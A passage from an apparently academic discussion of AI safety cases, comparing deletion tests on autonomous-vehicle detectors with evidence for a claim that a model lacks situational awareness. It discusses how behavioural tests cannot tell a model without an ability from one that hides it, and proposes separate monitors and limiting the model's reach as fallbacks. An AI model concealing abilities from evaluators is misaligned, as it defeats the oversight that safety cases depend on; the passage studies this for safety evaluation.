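Koopman, Kane and Black left open whether this problem requires a full solution to explainable AI. The modular vehicle in the worked verdict didn't require one. The reviewer accepted a claim about detection without knowing how the network turns pixels into "pedestrian", because testers could delete the detection and see that the vehicle no longer braked. Without that explanation, they have to test more kinds of clothing, bodies and weather. A reliable account of what the network responds to could reduce that testing considerably.

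A single opaque network may have no detection that testers can delete. If the developer can't redesign it around a readable list of detections, only evidence from inside the network can support a claim that the vehicle brakes because it detects people. Without that evidence, the safety case has to rely on a separate monitor or on representative driving.

The case for requiring evidence about a model's internal states is strongest for DeepMind's claim, because DeepMind says that its model lacks an ability, situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues point out that a behavioural test can't distinguish a model without this ability from one that has it but doesn't act on it, and they criticise DeepMind for not examining the model's internal states. Testers can't run the equivalent of a counterfactual track test here, because they can't remove an ability they haven't located.

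Current explanation methods may not fill the gap left by behavioural tests. Many different explanations can fit even a tiny network perfectly, and a probe that finds no awareness may have missed it. The review recommends several kinds of evidence and gives no example of a network explanation that supports a failure rate of one in a billion. If a developer can't support an inability claim with evidence from inside the model, the remaining option is to limit what the model can reach and base the safety case on those limits.
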